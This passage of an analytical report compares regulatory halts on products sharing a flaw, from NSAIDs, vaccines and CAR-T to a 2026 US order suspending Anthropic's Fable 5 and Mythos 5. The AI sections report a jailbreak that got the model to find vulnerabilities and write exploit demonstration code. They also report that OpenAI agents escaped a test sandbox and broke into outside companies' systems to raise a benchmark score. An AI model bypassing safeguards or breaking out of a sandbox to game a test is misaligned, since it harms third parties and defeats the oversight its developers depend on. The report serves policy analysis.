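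In the FDA memo behind the agency's decision, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Jenkins and Seligman (2005) argued for acting on a wider class than the three new COX-2 drugs. These drugs overlapped with some older NSAIDs in how selectively they blocked COX-2, and large trials had found no clear difference in heart risk between COX-2 drugs and either ibuprofen or diclofenac. The older drugs' decades on the market offered little reassurance, because heart attacks are so common that doctors' reports would not reveal a small increase.

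Jenkins and Seligman therefore recommended treating the risk as a class effect of all NSAIDs except aspirin, which prevents heart attacks in some patients. In April 2005 the FDA asked for a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on every other prescription NSAID. Jenkins and Seligman had taken into account that a warning on the COX-2 drugs alone might lead patients to switch to ibuprofen or diclofenac, believing they were avoiding the danger.

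The FDA also asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, and Pfizer suspended sales. The heart risk alone would not have justified a withdrawal, because no data showed that it was worse for Bextra than for other NSAIDs. But Bextra also caused severe skin reactions, apparently more often than other COX-2 drugs, and the agency had received seven reports of deaths from them. Doctors could not predict who would have a reaction. Bextra had no proven advantage over other NSAIDs, and patients could choose from more than 20 of them.

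The decision was closer than that reasoning suggests, because the FDA's advisers had voted 17 to 13 that Bextra's benefits justified keeping it on sale. Rheumatologists strongly favoured letting patients choose. The advisers supported Celebrex by 31 to 1. Europe's regulator, the EMEA, also distinguished between the drugs that June, when it required stronger heart warnings for all COX-2 drugs but suspended only Bextra.

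### What PRECISION added

The PRECISION trial, which Steven Nissen and colleagues published in 2016, tested whether Celebrex was more dangerous to the heart than two older NSAIDs, naproxen and ibuprofen. It followed about 24,000 arthritis patients who had heart disease or a raised risk of it. Heart attacks, strokes or deaths from cardiovascular causes occurred in 2.3 per cent of those assigned to Celebrex, 2.5 per cent of those assigned to naproxen and 2.7 per cent of those assigned to ibuprofen. Celebrex met the trial's standard for being no worse than either.

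Critics objected that the trial, which Pfizer paid for, favoured Celebrex. Most patients could take no more than 200 milligrams of it a day, half the lowest dose that had caused concern in the earlier trial, while doctors could raise the doses of the other two drugs further. More than two-thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug, and over a quarter left before follow-up ended, both of which can hide a real difference between the drugs.

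PRECISION supports the FDA's decision to leave Celebrex on sale at ordinary doses, but it cannot show that higher doses are safe. Without a placebo group, it also could not measure how much risk all three drugs add. Later evidence has supported the class warning more than the FDA's early confidence in short-term use. In 2005 Jenkins and Seligman thought brief use at low doses carried little or no extra heart risk. In 2015 the FDA strengthened the warning, adding that the risk could rise within the first weeks.

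### Two vaccines and the same rare clots

In early 2021, doctors in Europe found that a few people given AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine developed dangerous blood clots along with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The vaccine used a modified chimpanzee adenovirus to carry its genetic instructions. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine used the same platform with a human adenovirus.

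On April 13 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Six women had developed the same kind of clots after about 6.8 million doses, and one had died. The United States had not authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine, so there was no second product to stop. The pause gave officials time to look for more cases and to tell doctors to avoid heparin, which is commonly used to treat clots but could make this condition worse. Officials ended the pause after ten days, having confirmed 15 cases in about 8 million doses, and added a warning.

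Denmark went further and dropped AstraZeneca's vaccine from its national programme on April 14 and Johnson & Johnson's on May 3. Its epidemic was under control, most of the people at highest risk had already had a vaccine, and it could use the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which contained no adenovirus. Danish officials did not claim that the two vaccines they dropped did more harm than good everywhere. They accepted that dropping Johnson & Johnson's would delay some younger people's doses by up to four weeks. Later in May, Denmark let people choose either vaccine outside the main programme after talking to a doctor.

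Both decisions were reasonable, because the same clotting risk mattered more where COVID-19 was a smaller threat and other vaccines were available. The United States moved closer to Denmark's position in May 2022, when the FDA limited the Johnson & Johnson vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another, after 60 confirmed clotting cases and nine deaths. Evidence for a class effect also grew stronger. In 2023 Warkentin and colleagues described similar clotting antibodies in two patients with ordinary adenovirus infections, which suggests that the virus can set off the reaction without a vaccine.

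### A cancer warning for CAR-T treatments

CAR-T treatments are immune cells (T cells) taken from a patient, given a gene that helps them attack cancer, and returned to the body. Manufacturers usually add the gene with a retroviral or lentiviral vector, so the treatments carry a version of the insertion risk that led to the FDA's gene therapy holds. In November 2023 the FDA announced that it was investigating new T-cell cancers in patients who had received CAR-T treatments.

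By the end of that year the agency knew of 22 such cancers among more than 27,000 US doses, according to BioSpace's *FDA Reveals More Details on 22 CAR-T Secondary Cancer Cases*. That is about one for every 1,200 doses, though some cases may have gone unreported. According to the National Cancer Institute, the cancer cells in several cases contained genes used to make the treatment, so the altered cells may have become cancerous. Other cases may have had different causes. Among 724 patients treated at Stanford, researchers found one T-cell lymphoma and no evidence that the added gene had caused it.

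The FDA judged that the risk of T-cell cancer applied to all six approved CAR T-cell therapies that target the cancer-cell proteins CD19 or BCMA. In April 2024 it announced a boxed warning for the whole group and advised doctors to monitor patients for new cancers for life (FDA, 2024). It did not stop any of the treatments. Patients already had serious blood cancers, and the agency had concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks (AABB, *FDA Investigating Risk of T-Cell Malignancy Following Certain CAR T-Cell Therapies*, 2023).

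In June 2025 the FDA relaxed a separate set of restrictions on the same six products. Hospitals no longer needed special certification or immediate access to a drug for treating severe immune reactions. Those rules dealt with immune reactions and nerve problems, which doctors had learned to manage. The FDA still required manufacturers to follow patients for 15 years to check for new cancers (FDA, 2025). It could relax one control without weakening the other because it had kept the two risks separate.

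### Stopping a class, warning it or removing one drug

The strength of the evidence for a class effect does not explain why the FDA chose different measures. The agency stopped the drugs that block nerve growth factor when it had one case from a rival company, but only warned about NSAIDs when it had large trials of several drugs.

| Class | Action against the class | Action against one product |
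|---|---|---|
| Nerve growth factor blockers | Two FDA holds on trials | FDA refused to approve tanezumab |
| NSAIDs | FDA boxed warning, except for aspirin | Merck withdrew Vioxx; FDA had Bextra removed |
| Adenovirus COVID-19 vaccines | Denmark dropped both from its programme | FDA paused and later restricted Johnson & Johnson's |
| CAR-T treatments for CD19 or BCMA | FDA boxed warning and lifelong monitoring | None |

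What patients stood to lose better explains the FDA's decisions. The agency has stopped a class when the drugs were still experimental, the harm was severe and irreversible, and the products shared a plausible cause of that harm. Most patients in those trials lost access only to an unproven treatment, and the agency made exceptions for people with few alternatives, as when it stopped the retroviral stem-cell trials in 2003. Once millions of people rely on a class, or some have no comparable treatment, stopping it can do more harm than the side effect.

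The FDA removed one NSAID, Bextra, from the market because it had an extra hazard and no advantage over its rivals. The risk shared by the whole class was not a reason to single out Bextra, because patients who switched to another NSAID would still face it.

A class warning works only if doctors and patients can act on it. People taking NSAIDs can use a lower dose for a shorter time, and doctors can watch CAR-T patients for new cancers. Pfizer proposed a warning and regular X-rays for tanezumab, but X-rays could reveal damage only after it had happened, and doctors could not reverse it.

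## The 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a weakness that Anthropic said its rivals' models shared. The public version was offline for almost three weeks. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had previously forced a developer to suspend general access to a model. The FDA acted more broadly when it suspected that blocking nerve growth factor damaged joints, stopping all three companies that were testing such drugs.

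### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations, which used it to defend software as part of its Project Glasswing.

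Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy also warned Bessent about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other companies'.

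The government acted only on Anthropic's models. An Anthropic source said officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

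US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not bar Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the company's other models stayed available. Its rivals' models also stayed available.

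Airlines could ground only the 777s with one make of engine because they knew which aircraft had it. The order against Anthropic was aimed at only some users, but the company had no equivalent record of who they were, so all users lost access.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter did not describe the jailbreak or explain how such users would benefit.

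David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave a fuller account in a statement reproduced in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, by the newsletter writer thezvi. He argued that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, the public would have Mythos's hacking abilities. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

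A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and never refused to fix anything. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and an official replied that the company had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. Both statements could be true, since Anthropic had said publicly at launch that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

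Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

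Sacks denied any link to that dispute. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* nonetheless objects to using export controls selectively against a disfavoured company without published criteria. The order's scope gives some support to Sacks. The Commerce Department left Anthropic's older models alone, which suggests it was worried about this model's abilities as well as the company's conduct. By contrast, after Jesse Gelsinger's death, the FDA stopped all eight trials at the institute responsible because it doubted how staff worked there.

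### Did other models have the same weakness?

An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The official said any model that reached that bar would have to go through the administration first. This amounts to a capability trigger, but the official named no test or score for determining when a model had reached it.

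Anthropic denied that the jailbreak had exposed any ability unique to Mythos. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than it justified. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the issue existed across leading models, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned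 model* (2026).

Officials maintained that the jailbreak had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who led the open letter, disagreed. He said Fable could show that a flaw was exploitable, but only the Mythos versions could turn such findings into fully automated attacks. The public evidence on the behaviour in the Amazon report favours Anthropic, because the government has published no tests showing anything more dangerous.

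The government had a stronger argument about what the jailbreak might lead to. The same jailbreak could do more harm on Fable than on a weaker model, because Fable is more capable. Finding one minor jailbreak also makes it more likely that worse ones exist. As thezvi points out, Britain's AI Security Institute had demonstrated a more substantial jailbreak before Fable's release and had reported progress towards a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30.

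Models from different companies can therefore share a weakness without being equally dangerous. Anthropic's broadest objection was that the government's standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The objection holds if any narrow jailbreak justifies a halt, because every current model has some. It is weaker if a halt also requires that the model's hacking abilities exceed those of all other models. The government never published a standard, so critics could not tell which it had applied. The Cato Institute argued that if the restrictions were necessary, the administration should also have limited many models from other companies.

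Halting Fable 5 for a few days while experts checked Amazon's report was defensible as a precaution. Halting Mythos 5 on the same evidence was harder to justify. Anthropic had vetted the organisations that used it and deliberately given them a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards was little evidence of the risk they posed. Concern about which organisations had access was a better reason, but the government could have had particular ones removed. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had already cut off one telecommunications firm at officials' request.

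### A legal tool that names one company

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a company privately and immediately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. To stop every comparable model this way, it would have had to write to each developer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the department could cover a class by identifying the technical features that concerned it and publishing a control on every model with them.

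The letter relied on two legal grounds. One, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about military intelligence use, but called a licence requirement for all foreigners worldwide unprecedented. Anthropic was already blocking access from countries the government considers adversaries, which meant much of the order's added effect fell on allies.

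Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as an export. A customer sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. The department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

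Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework plausible at first sight, but thought a blanket ban depended on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was similarly sceptical, partly because the rules do not count potential access to a technology as a release of it. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later.

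The order restricted access to the models but not training. Anthropic could keep improving them or train a successor, although its foreign employees could not use them for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that export controls on a model could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A halt on access can keep a model away from people who would misuse it, but it does little about a hazard that arises during training or testing, as happened at OpenAI a month later.

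### What brought the models back

The June 12 letter applied "until further notice" and included instructions for Anthropic to apply for a licence, but it set no technical condition for lifting the halt. In the first week, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, though many experts thought such safeguards were impossible.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, though it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government could choose who used Mythos, but once Fable was public again, the government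 would have to rely on Fable's safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did rate the old safeguards that highly, the case for the original order looks weaker.

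Anthropic also made commitments about future models:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

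The classifier addressed one known technique, but people might still find others. The commitments to early testing better address that wider concern, but they apply more to the next release than to this one. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the risk "now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to revise the scope of the controls if circumstances changed.

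The new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sent them to the less capable Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable had become worse and was refusing basic biology questions. The coding complaints fit Anthropic's description of the change. The biology complaints are harder to attribute to the order, since Fable already restricted some biology questions when it was first released.

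### Customers and substitutes

Published evidence of customers switching to rivals is thin. CEPA, a think tank, says Chinese competitors gained ground while the models were offline. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised affected businesses to disable or reroute any software that relied on the two models. Many could switch to Opus 4.8 and remain Anthropic customers. Few companies had had time to build much around Fable, which had been public for only three days. The effect on customers would probably be larger if a government withdrew a model they had used for months.

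The open letter's signatories worried more about security work. Defenders lost the best available tools for finding flaws, while attackers could still use other models. Stamos thought Chinese models that anyone can download were not far behind Fable at analysing security flaws. If he was right, the halt did little to limit attackers who could use those models instead. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired during the halt.

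At the government's request, Anthropic's rival OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners on June 26, then released them more widely in July. OpenAI called this a short-term step. The request delayed access to finished models by weeks at most and did not require OpenAI to stop training.

### OpenAI's halts on its own work

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior (OpenAI, 2026).

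In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. This kind of training improves a model through scored attempts at tasks. Besides the break-in, OpenAI cited preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules, reports tbreak.

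OpenAI used the time to strengthen its test environments and expand its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It first wanted smaller runs to test its safeguards and provide "more evidence of alignment", in the words of its announcement, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. Alignment here means that a model reliably does what its developers intend.

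| Halt in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's training and other models; rivals' models | New classifier, government testing and commitments |
| OpenAI, at the government's request, June | General release of GPT-5.6 | Access for a small group of partners | OpenAI released the models more widely in July |
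| OpenAI, after the July break-in | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs | Most training resumed after new security measures; the largest run was still on hold in August |

OpenAI's halts on its own training had advantages over the government's order. The company knew what had gone wrong in its systems, could stop the kind of training that worried it, and did not have to withdraw a product people were using. But it also decided how much to stop and when to resume, at a time when delay could cost it business. Outside reviewers could examine the July incident but had no power to keep the training stopped.

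No rival is known to have slowed its training in response to the June order or to either of OpenAI's halts. According to tbreak, Anthropic and Meta reported similar break-ins by their own models in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Other companies therefore had some reason to think they shared the problem. Employees of several leading developers wrote in a petition for coordinated limits on AI development that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's main pause also lasted only two weeks and became public afterwards, so rivals had little chance to match it in time.

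## What decided the scope across the cases

Regulators usually stopped the products they thought shared a flaw. They could make a halt narrower if they could identify the affected units. Where substitutes were poor, they often made exceptions or issued a warning instead. Cost and public trust affected how long halts lasted more than what they covered.

| Case | Evidence at the time | Thought to be shared | Scope | Substitutes | Who decided | Duration | In hindsight |
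|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | Crash, then cracks that inspections had missed | Pylon design | One type | Other jets | FAA | 37 days | Wide for the cracks, right for the slats |
| Soviet-design reactors, 1999 on | Safety assessments | Lack of full containment | Two designs, in candidate countries | Coal, imports | EU members and candidates | Permanent | Stronger case for Ignalina than for upgraded reactors |
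| Retroviral trials, 2003 | Two leukaemias in France | Vector type, in stem cells | 30 trials, many sponsors | Transplants or nothing | FDA | Six weeks until advisers backed restarts | Right |
| Nerve growth factor drugs, 2010 on | Joint damage with two drugs | Target in the body | All companies | Older painkillers | FDA | Most of five years | First hold right, second less necessary |
| Japan's reactors, 2011 on | Meltdowns at one plant | Weak regulation | Whole class | Imported fuel, saving power | Ministers, local governments, new regulator | Over four years for most; 18 still idle | Right at first, too long for some |
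| Germany's oldest reactors, 2011 | Accident abroad | Doubtful safety assumptions | Seven reactors, by age | Coal, gas, imports | Federal and state governments | Three months, then permanent | Short halt defensible; closure was a policy choice |
| 787, 2013 | Two battery failures | Battery | One type | Other jets | FAA | Three months | Right |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Two similar crashes | Control software | One series | Older 737s, Airbus jets | Foreign regulators, then FAA | 20 months | Right scope, months late |
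| 777, 2021 | Broken fan blade | Blade design | One engine family | Other 777s | FAA | 15 months | Right |
| bluebird bio, early 2021 | One leukaemia | Exact vector | Two diseases | Existing care | FDA | Four months | Left out the more dangerous vector |
| 737-9, 2024 | One lost door plug | Plug and its fitting | Aircraft with the plug | Other jets | FAA | Three weeks | Reasonable; the fault lay in factory work |
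| A320, 2025 | One sudden drop | Software version | That version | Hardly needed | Airbus, EASA, FAA | Days | Unclear; cause unproven |
| MD-11 and DC-10, 2025 | One crash | Pylon design | Related types | Trucks, other freighters | FAA | Six months for the MD-11 | Right for the MD-11, unclear for the DC-10 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | One jailbreak | Abilities that officials thought rivals lacked | Two models | Rivals' and older models | Commerce Department | 19 days | Weak case for Mythos; no published standard |

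The Fable figure covers June 12 to July 1, when access began to return (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

### Shared causes and traceable parts

In most of these cases, the scope roughly matched the feature that officials thought the products shared. The clearest mismatches are the Soviet-design reactors, among which Russia's RBMKs kept running; Germany's reactors, which were chosen by age; and the two Anthropic models, whose rivals stayed online although several could do what had alarmed officials. Safety regulators did not make any of these three decisions.

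The match between a halt's scope and the regulator's belief in a shared cause is partly circular, because a regulator that wants a wide halt has a reason to say that the products share a flaw. A better test is whether the scope changed when new evidence arrived but the agency and the law stayed the same. The FAA extended its DC-10 order within hours of learning about cracks that forklifts did not seem to explain. The FDA widened its gene therapy halt from three trials to 30 after a second case of leukaemia, and its painkiller halt from one company to three after one patient's hip was damaged. These changes are good evidence that belief in a shared cause affected the scope.

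But that belief did not always lead to a halt. After the first MAX crash, the FAA decided that MCAS, which every MAX had, needed a new design, yet the fleet kept flying. The FDA believed that almost all NSAIDs raised the risk of heart attacks, but it only changed their labels.

A regulator also has to know which units have the flaw. Missing records widened the halts on the 737-9 and on Anthropic's models, whereas airlines could identify the 777s with the suspect engine.

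Regulators sometimes leave out products they could easily identify, and poor records don't explain those cases. The FAA let the 737-900ER fly even though it knew the plane had the same door plug as the grounded planes. The FDA knew which of bluebird's trials used its other vector, Lenti-D, and left them out of its hold.

### Substitutes and who pays

Good substitutes make a halt easier to accept. The FDA had Bextra taken off the market when patients had many other NSAIDs. But it let dying cancer patients stay in trials of drugs that it had stopped for everyone else. Denmark dropped two COVID-19 vaccines because it had other vaccines. France, which depended on a single type of reactor, kept all its plants running.

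Japan is the strongest case against this explanation. It let all its reactors go idle despite warnings of power shortages, although the shortages did help two at Ohi restart. Lithuania also closed a plant that had supplied most of its electricity.

Who pays for a halt is a less reliable guide to its scope. Existing EU members demanded reactor closures that the candidate countries partly paid for, and foreign regulators grounded the MAX before regulators in the US, where it was built. But EASA acted against the A320, Europe's most important airliner, on the same day that Airbus issued its warning, and Germany closed its own reactors and compensated their owners. Costs seem to matter more once a halt has begun. They may have helped persuade European governments to let the DC-10 fly again before the FAA did in 1979.

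### Legal units and public trust

The FDA's holds usually apply to one sponsor, as its legal powers would suggest. The Commerce Department's letter also applied to one company. But the FDA stopped many sponsors in 2003, and the FAA chose a narrow scope for the MAX though its powers hardly limited its choice. The unit the law applies to therefore did not decide the scope in those two cases. It matters more in court, where Hesse lost the Biblis case.

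Distrust of the regulator best explains the scope of Japan's nuclear shutdown, because a reactor's existing approval no longer reassured people. It does not explain the scope of the MAX grounding. The FAA's reputation suffered badly, but no regulator grounded every aircraft the FAA had certified. Other regulators trusted the FAA less, so they did their own reviews, which delayed the MAX's return abroad.

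Distrust of a company can also widen a halt, but only to that company's other products. The FDA's hold after Jesse Gelsinger's death followed that pattern.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have tried to measure how often failures have a shared cause. A reactor may have two identical pumps so that one can take over if the other fails. The beta factor is the share of a pump's failures that come from a cause affecting both:

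β = failures from a shared cause ÷ all failures

Even a small beta can make joint failures much more common. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts to start it. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together once in a million attempts. With a beta of 0.02, both would fail about once in 50,000 attempts, or about 20 times as often.

That value is realistic for US reactors. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, put the average for pairs of components at about 0.02, using records from 1997 to 2015. The previous estimate, which used records from 1991 to 2005, was 0.04. Their highest value was about 0.15, for water-intake screens clogged by extreme conditions.

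The value falls as components become less alike. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) assumes 2 to 20 per cent within one safety system of a typical reactor, but only 0.02 to 2 per cent across different systems in the same plant. Causes that affect several systems include poor safety culture and bad procedures, which most such models leave out. Japan's shutdown was based on a cause of this kind.

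The beta factor has several known weaknesses:

- **It averages over very different causes.** Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, found that their starting estimates for environmental causes, such as debris or extreme weather, were two to three times the general one. For faults inside a component, they were about half.
- **The data are thin.** Engineers know a lot about how often components fail but very little about the shared part, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains. Shared-cause events at US reactors fell from about 33 a year around 2000 to about three a year by 2020, which is good for safety but makes the share harder to estimate.
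- **It can depend on judgement.** *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a method in which analysts grade a system on eight factors. The worst grades on all eight give a beta of 0.3 and the best give 0.001.
- **It treats shared failures as all or nothing.** In Ma and Kvarfordt's averages for groups of three components, a shared cause disabled all three only about a quarter of the time.
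- **It may not transfer.** The US figures come from components within one reactor unit, and Ma and colleagues expect weaker links between units.

Beta also differs from the chance that another product has the same flaw. It may be lower than that chance, because it counts only components that fail at about the same time, and two aircraft with the same defective bearing can break years apart. It may also be higher, because rival products usually have less in common than two identical pumps. Beta is most useful to a regulator as a starting point. Most component failures at US reactors have had no shared cause, so a regulator needs specific evidence before assuming that a flaw is widespread.

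### A rule for stopping other products

A regulator that has stopped one product can use a simple rule to decide about the others. Let s be the chance that they share the flaw, h the harm expected from leaving them in use if they do, and c the net cost of stopping them. The regulator should stop them when:

s × h > c

The cost c includes any substitution effect. Both h and c should cover the same period, such as the next month, so the regulator can repeat the comparison as evidence arrives.

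The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose s is 0.3, h is 100 and c is 20, with harm and cost in the same units. The expected harm is 30, which is more than the cost of 20, so the regulator should stop the other products. If investigation then lowers s to 0.1, the expected harm falls to 10 and the regulator should release them. The break-even value of s is c ÷ h, or 0.2.

How far an inspection lowers s depends on how reliably it finds the flaw. Suppose inspectors find the flaw three times in four when it is present, and this time they find nothing. The chance that the products have the flaw and the inspectors missed it is 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075, and the chance that there is no flaw is 0.7. So s falls to 0.075 ÷ (0.075 + 0.7), or about 0.1, which is low enough to end the halt. If inspectors would find the flaw only one time in four, s falls only to about 0.24 and the halt should continue.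 The FAA faced this problem in 1979, when it learned that aircraft with cracked pylons had passed inspection.

A regulator can also reduce h without stopping anything. If extra monitoring halved h from 100 to 50, the expected harm at s = 0.3 would be 15, and the products could stay in use. The US nuclear regulator used similar reasoning after Fukushima, when it ordered new equipment but let reactors keep running.

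The rule helps explain why the same evidence can justify different halts. Grounding the few DC-10s still flying in 2025 caused little disruption, but stopping Zolgensma over a tumour linked to another product would have done its patients great harm.

### When users switch to rivals

People who lose one product often move to a similar one, which may have the same flaw. Suppose a fraction m of use moves to rivals, and each rival has the flaw with chance s. If a flawed rival is as dangerous as the original and the remaining use stops or becomes safe, a share m × s of the expected harm continues. The halt removes only:

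1 − m × s

If m is 0.8 and s is 0.9, both invented values, the halt removes 28 per cent of the expected harm. If s is 0.1 instead, it removes 92 per cent. Grounding the MAX removed nearly all the danger from MCAS, however many passengers moved to other jets, because those jets did not have MCAS.

The Anthropic order is harder to judge. Anthropic's tests suggest that s was high for the behaviour Amazon had reported, but officials believed a jailbreak of a less capable model would do less harm. If rivals with the flaw were half as dangerous, the same invented values would give a reduction of 64 per cent. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many Fable users switched to rivals.

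A high value of s therefore makes a narrow halt less effective and strengthens the case for a wide one. If the drawbacks of a wide halt are too great, a milder measure on every product may still work better than stopping one product. With the first set of numbers, a safeguard that cut the harm from every product by 40 per cent would protect the original product's users better than the narrow halt would, and would also protect people who already used its rivals. The FDA had a similar reason to put its heart warning on older NSAIDs as well as the new ones.

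### What the rule leaves out

The rule requires values for s, h and c, but in the first days these are mostly guesses. The FAA's crash forecast for the MAX, for instance, depended heavily on one guess about pilots. A regulator should therefore try a range of values and see whether the decision changes.

Adding up expected harm also hides who suffers it, such as the babies born near the Tennessee Valley's coal plants. And when the expected harm is equal, the rule treats a small chance of a catastrophe the same as a larger chance of a lesser accident. Some members of Germany's Ethics Commission rejected that kind of comparison for nuclear power.

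Some halts are also hard to reverse. An airline can bring back a stored aircraft when s falls, but Germany's reactors lost their right to operate. A halt that may become permanent needs a higher c than one lasting a few weeks.

Halts also change behaviour, because a company that expects to lose its product whenever it reports a problem has a reason to report less. Chubu Electric manipulated earthquake data when it wanted to restart Hamaoka. The rule compares the harms of a single decision, so it leaves out the information a regulator might lose in later ones.

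### The missing cases

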